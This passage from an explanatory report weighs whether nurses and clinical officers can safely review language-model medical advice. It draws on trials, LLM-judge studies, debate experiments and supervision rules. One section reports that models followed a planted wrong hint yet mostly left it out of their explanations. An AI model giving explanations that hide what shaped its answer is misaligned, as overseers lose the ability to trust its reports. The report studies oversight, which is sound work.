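The benefit depended heavily on management. In the first month, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and sent each officer their own rate of unresolved alerts and how they ranked among their peers. The rate for officers with the tool fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. This may be because they learned to avoid common mistakes,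 or partly because they learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts.

Korom and colleagues also compared the final colour of the alert with the physicians' ratings, including visits where the officer never saw the colour:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

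The colours are informative, but a green tick is weak reassurance. A nurse whose warfarin plan got a green tick could reasonably feel that somebody had checked it, yet in these clinics a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error. The software also checks only what the officer has typed, so an antibiotic left out of the notes won't trigger an alert.

### Did the patients do better?

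Better notes help patients only if they lead to better care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

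Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious for an outcome that affects one patient in fifty, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

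A panel of Kenyan family physicians again rated the notes higher for both diagnosis and treatment when the officer had the tool. The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but a trial of this size could not rule out rare harms.

### Which advice did the staff follow?

In the Penda trial, officers mostly accepted too little of the model's advice, although laboratory work on automation bias would lead one to expect them to accept too much. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was clinically justified in only 28.4%.

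Some of those officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down. One complained in Korom's survey that the software marked her red for prescribing injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. But unwritten reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the gap. The trial also offered no extra incentives to use the tool, and Penda's earlier experience suggests that such incentives matter.

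The pattern looks worse in a review of an earlier version, which officers had to open by pressing a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed 1,469 real visits from 2024. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and some or all of that advice appeared in the officer's final notes in 67 of them (58%). Officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

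Officers may have adopted bad advice at a higher rate than good advice because the bad advice often agreed with what they already planned to do. A later audit of the 37 cases that the physicians had classed as major safety concerns found that most were omissions, for instance where the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer in that position "adopts" harmful advice by leaving her plan unchanged. Since officers made no changes in 62% of all visits, advice that agreed with them would naturally have a high adoption rate. The patient is no better off under this explanation, but some of the fault shifts from the officer's trust in the model to the model's failure to correct her plan.

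Clinicians' notes leave out whatever the clinician missed, so researchers cannot use them alone to measure how often staff pick the right advice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by having a physician examine every patient as well. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma, wrote a plan for each patient, received a model's feedback and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then saw the patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and afterwards assessed the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

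The workers liked the feedback. Across 660 visits, they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and made an error in 0.5%.

The physicians saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that figure by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. Workers left out a needed medicine slightly less often, but they ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Workers followed roughly a third of the recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought them closer to the physician, even though they had written their own plan first and the researchers had trained them to treat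 the feedback as fallible and adopt only what they agreed with.

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to judge the plans for 59 of the patients on paper. These doctors found errors 15.8 percentage points less often in the revised plans, while the physicians who had met the same patients found a difference of 3.6 points, again within the range of chance. The academic doctors may have been better judges of long-term risks such as untreated high blood pressure. But Penda's raters in Nairobi also worked from paper, which is a reason to be careful with their ratings.

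### A chatbot that writes before the specialist does

The best-known trial in which clinicians received a model's advice before seeing the patient involved experts. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups talked to PreA for about three and a half minutes before their appointment, one group alone and the other with a staff member's help. The specialist then spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report, which gave the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

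Consultations took 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists also rated the reports far more helpful than the usual ones, but those contained only the patient's age and sex.

A doctor who has 15 seconds with a ready-made diagnosis might just copy it. To check for copying, Tao and colleagues took 876 clinical notes and trained a classifier to pick out the 576 "assisted" notes, which came from patients who had used the chatbot PreA. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of assisted notes it found with the share of its "assisted" labels that were correct, was 0.57. Labelling the same notes by coin toss would also score about 0.57. Tao and colleagues call the classifier's result compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

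The result is decent evidence that doctors didn't copy text wholesale, since that would probably have left a recognisable style. But the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone, so a doctor who wanted its wording had to retype it. A hospital whose software puts the draft one click away from the chart shouldn't expect the same result.

The test is much weaker evidence about whether PreA influenced the doctors. If a specialist accepted PreA's diagnosis and wrote it in her own words, a classifier would have little to detect, especially across 24 specialties. When the researchers looked at diagnoses, tests and treatments separately, they compared how many each doctor had recorded, not which ones. A doctor who changed a diagnosis from asthma to heart failure because the chatbot suggested it would still have recorded one diagnosis.

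Other results from the same trial suggest that the reports did influence some doctors. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among the features they valued most. In a later comparison, the report agreed with the doctor's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and clearly disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor had left the diagnosis blank. The two therefore agreed in more than 90% of the cases that could be compared. This could be because PreA was accurate, because the doctors deferred to it, or both. Nobody planted errors or independently established the right diagnosis, so the trial cannot be used to estimate how often doctors catch PreA's mistakes.

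### Does the evidence favour the human going first?

None of these studies tested the same staff with the same model in both orders. The Kenyan and Nigerian researchers compared human-first work to work without a visible model, and the Chinese researchers compared model-first work to work without any model. The staff, patients and outcomes also differed between studies, so the results cannot show which order produces fewer errors.

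Staff can form a plan before or after they see the model's advice, and each order is likely to lead to a different mistake. Staff who have already committed to a plan tend to keep it, even when the advice against it is sound, while staff who see the model's answer first may never form a plan of their own. Which mistake harms patients more depends on how good the model is. When 92% of red alerts are appropriate, ignoring them is usually more harmful, and it becomes more so as newer models replace GPT-4o.

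When the clinician goes first, the model's advice may also echo the clinician's view, as in the trial that Amoei and colleagues cite. The Penda audit suggests this happens in real clinics too, since the model's advice had endorsed mistakes already in the notes.

The main reason to prefer human-first order is therefore accountability. It shows what the clinician thought before seeing the model's advice, which the clinic can't reconstruct afterwards. That is a good reason to use it for a decision like the warfarin dose, where somebody may later have to explain the result, but it isn't evidence that the dose will be right more often.

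### Where there is no expert to ask

The comparisons so far have been between the reviewer and a doctor, but many patients have no access to a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to the Penda trial, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Supporters of these tools argue that the fair comparison is with the care a patient would otherwise get, from a clinical officer or health worker with nobody to consult. A tool that misses a third of treatment errors may still be worth having if nobody would catch any of those errors without it.

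Research in Rwanda gives this argument some support. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) drew on cases written by 101 community health workers. According to CHW Central (2026), several models answered more than 5,000 of the workers' questions, generally better than local clinicians and at far lower cost, though they did slightly worse in the local language. Because the test imitated a health worker who phones a doctor or senior nurse and, as The Borgen Project explains, accepts the first answer, it measured the advice without a reviewer.

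*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), another Rwandan study, comes closer to real visits with a plan to record consultations in two districts. According to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, the model reads the transcript and suggests a possible diagnosis, how to manage it and whether to refer the patient, and an expert panel assesses the result. The study is observational, so it can show whether the guidance is sound but not whether patients do better because of it. Funding is going ahead without that evidence. The Borgen Project reports that in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI tools to primary care workers across 1,000 clinics.

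The argument from scarcity is right that aided care shouldn't be compared with care from specialists who aren't there. It would be unreasonable to withhold a drug-interaction warning from a rural nurse because a haematologist would have done better. But the argument depends on aided care being better than unaided care, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Kano workers' plans allow this comparison, and their revised plans were hardly better than their originals. The Penda trial's results are compatible with a modest benefit to patients but don't establish one.

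The comparison also depends on what else a health system could do. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic significantly improved both care and patient outcomes. A physician costs far more than AI Consult, whose model use cost about four US cents per patient, so a government might reasonably want the tool anyway. But it should still treat the shortage of doctors as something it can change. The nurse in the warfarin case can sometimes reach a doctor, and a tool that made her less likely to call him would have to be better than the nurse and doctor together.

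In the 2024 Penda review, the model's advice reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits, and harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. A clinic could defend the tool on the grounds that 118 is more than 67, but a patient among the 67 could accept that and still want to know who decided on her treatment and why. Even if better evidence showed that aided care was clearly safer on average, it would justify giving the nurse the tool without settling who is accountable when a particular patient is harmed.

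In the randomised trial, the treating clinician formally kept full responsibility, and Kenya's medical device regulator had concluded that the tool was outside its remit. So an officer with three years of training was accountable for how she responded to advice from software that her employer had chosen and configured. The panel thought she usually handled the software's alerts wrongly. Her lack of expert support makes this arrangement harder to defend, because it was the reason she was given the tool.

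In one safety report from Korom's study, investigators could not establish whether an officer had seen the software's alerts about an infant who later died. The infant came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The officer had access to AI Consult, which generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether officers acknowledged them.

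## Can citations, explanations or a second model make up for missing expertise?

A nurse who can't work out a warfarin dose might still be able to judge the support for a dose that a language model recommends. She could read the guideline passage it cites, look for gaps in its explanation, or check whether a second model agrees. These aids would let her review the advice without knowing the right dose, provided that good support is easier to recognise than good advice.

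### What physicians did with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with an assistant called CORA. It searches a library of dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering, then displays the passages it used. The search adds little to a strong model's accuracy. It raised GPT-5's score on multiple-choice questions from 92.7% to 93.0%, so the main benefit of the citations would be that somebody can check them.

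Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and rated each passage on the question "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" Finally, the physician kept or changed the original answer.

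Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Part of the gain may have come from considering each question twice, and the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA to test this. The study also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material, fewer than half of the original set.

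Chanda and colleagues then separated two abilities that the average combines. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both, while one who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance. The physicians in this study scored 64.3% on AI reliance and 64.6% on self-reliance.

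Both figures changed sharply with the physician's opinion of the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's answer when it was right | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who found the citations supportive tended to follow CORA, whether this corrected an error or introduced one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the bottom row covers only 48 decisions and its confidence intervals are wide (17–53% with a supportive citation and 79–100% without). The cause is also uncertain because the study did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted her answer might have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change her mind.

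Perceived support was also a fairly poor guide to whether CORA was right. In 23 of the 48 decisions (48%) where CORA was wrong and the physician had just answered correctly, the physician still judged that a passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the share was 121 of 171 (71%). Rejecting advice that seemed unsupported was not safe either, because CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where the physician saw no support (the table's right-hand column).

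Overall, the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that physicians ended with the right answer in 31 (34%) of those. Physicians were also wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. In total, they gave 128 wrong answers, compared with CORA's 92.

A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Suppose the warfarin draft cited a guideline passage recommending that warfarin patients with stable results have their INR tested every few weeks. The passage would be genuine and would match the draft's advice, but it wouldn't apply to a man who started an antibiotic yesterday. The nurse could read every word and reasonably conclude that the source supported the draft.

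All but three of CORA's 46 users had completed their residency, so any conclusion about non-experts is an inference. They would probably do worse, because the physicians who resisted CORA's errors could return to their own correct answer, which the nurse may not have. Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which citations increased non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

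### Explanations

An explanation might be easier to check than a citation, because a reader can sometimes notice a gap in an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is right. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases each from a scan and a short description. A control group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

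| Format of the advice | Radiologists' gain over the control group | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a list.

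Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice when the model is wrong. Their results support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, which may have looked so complete that radiologists stopped thinking of other possibilities. The evidence is much weaker when it is compared with a bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in those two formats. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so that group had better advice. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the advice, but it made no significant difference in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Those cases leave out the ones where the format mattered most, so the question is still open.

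The quality of the reasoning didn't seem to influence the radiologists much. In the step-by-step group, they followed a correct diagnosis in 90.8% of cases when the explanation was correct and in 94.0% when it contained an error. If specialists respond so little to faulty reasoning about scans, a nurse probably can't rely on noticing errors in reasoning about warfarin.

An explanation may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested this with 100 medical exam questions and three models from 2025. Each model gave an answer and its reasoning steps, and tied each step to a phrase in the question. The researchers then blanked out those phrases one at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which suggests that many of the stated reasons weren't necessary. (It doesn't prove this, because a question can contain several clues to the same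 diagnosis.)

In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, the researchers added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct one. The models chose that option in 74–85% of cases. The hint almost never appeared in ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations, and it appeared in about half of Claude's. If the nurse had told the model her own plan, its explanation might likewise not show that the plan had influenced the dose.

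### A second model as checker

A clinic could also have a second model, which researchers call a judge, check the draft before the nurse sees it. The judge receives the draft, and ideally the patient's record, and returns a score or a warning.

A second model is much better at catching errors when it can see the patient record. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six openly available models on AI agents' work in simulated patient records, such as checking a potassium level and ordering a replacement dose. The models judged correct work and 416 copies of it that each contained one planted error. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty work from correct work, and they flagged 56% of the correct work as unsafe. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data from the record, a majority of the six caught 87% of the errors.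 Ordinary software with fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%.

A clinic should probably expect less than 97%, since one researcher devised both the errors and the rules. A majority of the judges caught every tenfold dosing error and every action on the wrong patient, but only 35% of the cases where the agent had misreported a value from the record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. The one judge that its developer had adapted for medicine missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five missed none.

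False alarms would also be a problem. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of an agent's work were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Somebody would have to recognise the other three-quarters as false alarms, which a non-expert is poorly placed to do.

The error in the warfarin draft is an omission, which is especially hard for judges to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that they performed close to chance on omissions, but it also found a partial remedy. The judge listed the facts from the consultation and looked for each one in the note, instead of being asked whether anything was missing. The more sensitive of two versions of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. In the rural clinic, the judge could list the patient's medicines and check whether the draft takes account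 of each. That might well expose the missing antibiotic, as long as someone had entered it in the chart.

Model judges also have trouble with severity. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five models labelled answers to patients' questions. They matched the clinicians' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on missing content and 70.0% on the extent of possible harm. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may do better, but a non-expert would particularly want help with missing content and possible harm.

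### Who has checked the checkers?

Researchers have done little to establish how reliable these judges are in health care. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 relevant studies. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the rest was three. In 36 of the 49, researchers did not test the judge for bias, for example by checking whether it favoured longer answers or those from its own family of models. Only one study involved a system that had reached routine use.

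None of the 49 examined whether the judge had information about the individual patient or used it properly. This is a serious gap for a case like warfarin. Keeping a stable patient on 5 mg is good advice for most people but not for this man, and a judge that reads only the draft cannot detect the problem.

Li and colleagues also describe "shared ignorance". Two models that learned from similar text may lack the same knowledge, so the one acting as judge approves an error it would have made itself. Measuring how often the two models agree can't reveal this, since they also agree when both are wrong. In 27 of the 49 studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family.

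Simple arithmetic shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and the majority decides. If *p* is the chance that one judge is wrong and their errors are unrelated, then:

**chance that the majority is wrong = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³**

The first term covers the cases where exactly two judges are wrong, and the second covers those where all three are. With *p* at 0.15, the result is 6.1%. (Li and colleagues give 5.7%, which leaves out the second term.) If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that they always err together, the result rises to about 11.4%. The clinic would then be paying for three judges and getting results only slightly better than one judge would give.

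The 0.6 is an assumed but plausible worst case for judges from the same family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, though not specifically on clinical work. At that level, the majority of three would be wrong about 7.9% of the time, and ten judges would provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In Ghafouri's experiment, using all six judges instead of the best one raised the score for telling faulty work from correct work only from 0.81 to 0.85.

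Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A more capable judge should still make fewer mistakes, but the drafting model is more likely to share the ones that remain.

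For a non-expert, disagreement between models is therefore more useful than agreement. If one model recommends 5 mg and another recommends a lower dose, the nurse knows she should ask someone, even though she can't tell which is right. Agreement on 5 mg is weaker evidence that the dose is correct than it might seem.

### Letting two models argue

Debate is a more ambitious way to use a second model. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person who doesn't know the subject decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the weaknesses in the other's case.

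Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate between two AI models helps people judge unfamiliar claims. In experiments with 507 people, participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading. The questions covered ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A separate group questioned a single model that argued for one of the answers, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

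Participants started below 50% because the researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about each topic. Guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is still low. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, which would be a poor basis for choosing a dose. When a weaker model replaced the human, debate helped GPT-5.2 but not most of the other models.

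The experiment closest to health care is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which included participants' beliefs about COVID-19. People judged disputed claims more accurately after a debate between AI models than after advice from a single model, and the benefit was largest for those who already held mainstream views. An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used weaker models in place of human judges. These judges did clearly better with debate than unaided when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, but the results were otherwise mixed.

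Debate could help in the warfarin case because a model arguing for a lower dose would almost certainly mention the antibiotic, which is the fact the nurse most needs. But in these experiments the researchers supplied both answers and knew that one was true. In the clinic, somebody would have to propose the lower dose before a model could defend it, and both proposals might be wrong. The nurse would also have to read up to 600 words of argument while the patient waited, then decide which side was right about a subject she doesn't know.

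### Which checks need expertise?

CORA's question to physicians combined two tasks. Finding a statement in a passage takes careful reading. Deciding whether the passage contains *enough* to justify the answer takes knowledge of what else might matter. Separating tasks in this way gives a rough idea of what the nurse can reasonably check:

| Check | What she needs | Result for the warfarin draft |
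|---|---|---|
| Are the patient's identity and current dose right? | The chart | Passes |
| Is he allergic to anything the draft recommends? | The allergy list and the patient's own account | Passes |
| Does the draft take account of every medicine he is taking? | The chart and a conversation with him | Fails, because the antibiotic is missing |
| If the draft cites a source, is the statement there? | The passage | May pass |
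| Is the dose within the usual printed range? | A drug reference | Passes, because 5 mg is an ordinary dose |
| Does a reference table list an interaction between his medicines? | The table, and the habit of looking | Fails, because the table lists a 25–50% reduction |
| Does the cited advice apply to a patient like him? | Clinical judgement | Fails |
| What should the new dose be, and when should he have another test? | Clinical judgement | The draft's answers are wrong |

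This sorting is an inference from the studies above, none of which measured how well nurses carry out these checks. It also depends on how specific the reference is. If the table gave only a general range for warfarin, the wrong dose would pass the check.

Software could do several of the checks in the upper part of the table. Ghafouri's fixed rules caught every tenfold dosing error, wrong patient and skipped laboratory test, but missed every wrong code for a drug, test or referral. Unlike the rules and the judges, the nurse can ask the man what he has started taking. If another clinic prescribed the antibiotic, it might not be in the chart.

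A draft could pass every check she can do and still be unsafe, because each check covers only one kind of error. A failed check is much more informative, and the missing antibiotic is reason enough not to approve this draft. The interaction table would then narrow the dose to between 2.5 and 3.75 mg. She needs the doctor to choose a dose within that range, because the choice means weighing the man's age, kidney function and risk of a stroke.

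## What review protocols exist, and which of them suit a non-expert reviewer?

The nurse can tell from her own checks that the warfarin draft needs a doctor. Whether a doctor sees it depends on the clinic's review protocol, which sets who reviews drafts, when, how many they review, and what they do when unsure. Hospitals and laboratories had such protocols long before language models because they have always employed people with very different levels of skill.

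### How medicine supervises people

In most US teaching hospitals, a medical student can enter a drug order, but it takes effect only after a licensed doctor co-signs it. Residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, can usually place orders that take effect at once, and a senior doctor reviews the case later. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits residency programmes, recognises three levels of supervision. The supervisor may be present, be elsewhere but available to help, or review the care afterwards and give feedback. Residents get more freedom as they show they can handle it.

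Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and prescribe after shorter training than a doctor's, and their supervision is less uniform. Some workplaces require a doctor to co-sign their prescriptions, tests or referrals, while others rely on chart review, in which a doctor reads some of their records after the visit. The federal rules for rural health clinics require a physician to review records periodically but set no percentage. Tennessee has required a supervising physician to review at least 20% of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days, along with any chart where she prescribed a controlled drug or went outside the agreed protocol.

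The strictest rules concern cervical smears. Congress tightened the regulation of laboratories in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked staff were missing cancers. Most slides go first to a cytotechnologist, who is trained to recognise abnormal cells but is not a doctor. The regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, sets out what happens next:

- If she sees abnormal cells, or changes caused by inflammation or healing, a specially qualified doctor, normally a pathologist, must confirm the finding.
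- If she sees nothing wrong, she can report the slide as negative without a doctor's confirmation. But the laboratory must rescreen at least 10% of the cases its cytotechnologists call negative, and must finish doing so before it reports those results.
- The rescreened cases must include some chosen at random and some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or a suitably experienced cytotechnologist does the rescreening.
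- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work, or fit those 100 into less than eight hours. That allows just under five minutes per slide. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on her accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. The regulation forbids using the 100 as a target.

In all these arrangements, the supervisor usually knows as much as the person supervised, or more. A non-expert who reviews a model's advice is in the opposite position. A senior doctor who co-signs a student's order brings more knowledge to it, but the nurse has none to add about the dose. Requiring co-signature in her clinic would therefore add the paperwork without the main benefit.

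The rules for screening smears are more useful to a nurse, provided that the clinic gives her the cytotechnologist's role and not the supervisor's. A cytotechnologist has to notice that a slide might be abnormal and refer it to someone else, without deciding what the abnormality means. Another person rechecks a share of the slides she marked as normal. A nurse could screen the model's drafts in the same way, with a pharmacist rechecking some of those she approves.

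Rechecking a random tenth of approved drafts would remove few errors. In the earlier example, the nurse approved 280 wrong drafts, and a random tenth of her approvals would contain about 28 of them. A pharmacist who caught all 28 would lower the residual error rate only from 2.8% to 2.5%. Choosing which drafts to recheck by risk could stop many more errors. If half of the wrong drafts concerned blood thinners and a few other dangerous drugs, and drafts about those drugs made up a tenth of the total, the same effort could stop 140.

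The workload limit doesn't need to be adjusted for expertise, since anyone reads worse when hurried. The right limit for drafts is unknown, and the 100-slide limit can't simply be applied to a different task.

### Guardrailed AMIE: the model asks, a doctor advises

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol designed for a language model from the start. Google's system, guardrailed AMIE, runs on the company's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. It interviews patients by text but must not give them individual medical advice, whether a diagnosis or a recommendation about treatment or tests. A doctor supplies that advice later. The oversight is asynchronous because the doctor's review takes place after the conversation and before the patient receives any advice.

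AMIE interviews the patient in three stages. It takes a general history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them, and finally summarises what the patient has said so that the patient can correct it. A second component checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite the reply up to three times.

AMIE then writes a SOAP note, a format doctors have used for decades. "Subjective" is what the patient reported, "objective" is measurements and test results, "assessment" is the likely diagnosis, and "plan" is what to do. AMIE also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees all of this on one screen, next to the full transcript, and can edit any part of the note or message. The doctor then either releases the message or, if the information isn't good enough, arranges a follow-up consultation.

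Vedadi and colleagues tested the protocol on 60 scenarios, each played three times by the same actor: once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note as AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

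| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after the overseer's review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Message released, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. The comparison is also a little unfair to the human clinicians, who had to work by text chat under an unfamiliar restriction. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the trial probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

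The overseers were experienced doctors, but they seem to have made more of AMIE's diagnoses worse than better. Independent raters judged that their edits improved the diagnosis in 6.7% of AMIE's cases (about 4) and worsened it in 21.7% (about 13). For the early-career physicians' cases, edits improved the diagnosis in 20%. Some of the harm may have occurred because overseers often cut AMIE's explanation of its diagnoses to shorten a wordy note. The raters judged the overseer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. When they judged it inappropriate, the usual reason was that the overseer hadn't edited the note properly.

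The trial did not test non-expert review. Vedadi and colleagues recruited overseers who had more than five years' experience (the median was 12) and had already supervised other clinicians. The note's format would help a nurse in their place check the subjective and objective sections, which summarise a conversation she can read for herself. She could find a missing medicine or a wrong number. The format would not help her check the assessment and plan, because these are inferences and the transcript doesn't show whether they are right.

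The review screen also lacks the option a nurse would need most, a way to pass the case to someone who knows more. An overseer can only release the message or follow up with the patient. That makes sense for a screen designed with physicians, who were expected to make the final decision. A version for nurses would need a third button for referring the case, and the clinic would have to make sure that someone answered.

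### Does review save time if the reviewer checks everything?

Hospitals usually adopt drafting tools to save time, so they may not keep using a review protocol that saves none. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that drafts reports on how well patients with chronic diseases follow their treatment. Each paragraph appears beside a chart of the data behind it, so the physician can check a claim without searching for the source. In a pilot, three physicians reviewed 24 drafts. They rated the quality about the same as their own reports and changed only about 8% of the content, but they reported no saving in time or effort.

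Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians felt responsible for every line, so they checked every line even when the drafts were accurate. With only three physicians, this observation is preliminary. It is compatible with the time saved in the AMIE trial, where the model replaced the whole patient interview as well as the writing.

Physicians who check everything are following the sign-off rule. A hospital that expects a drafting tool to save much reviewing time probably also expects its staff to check less. A non-expert reviewer faces the same pressure to check less, but knows less about which parts are safe to skip.

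### Utah: from every case to a sample

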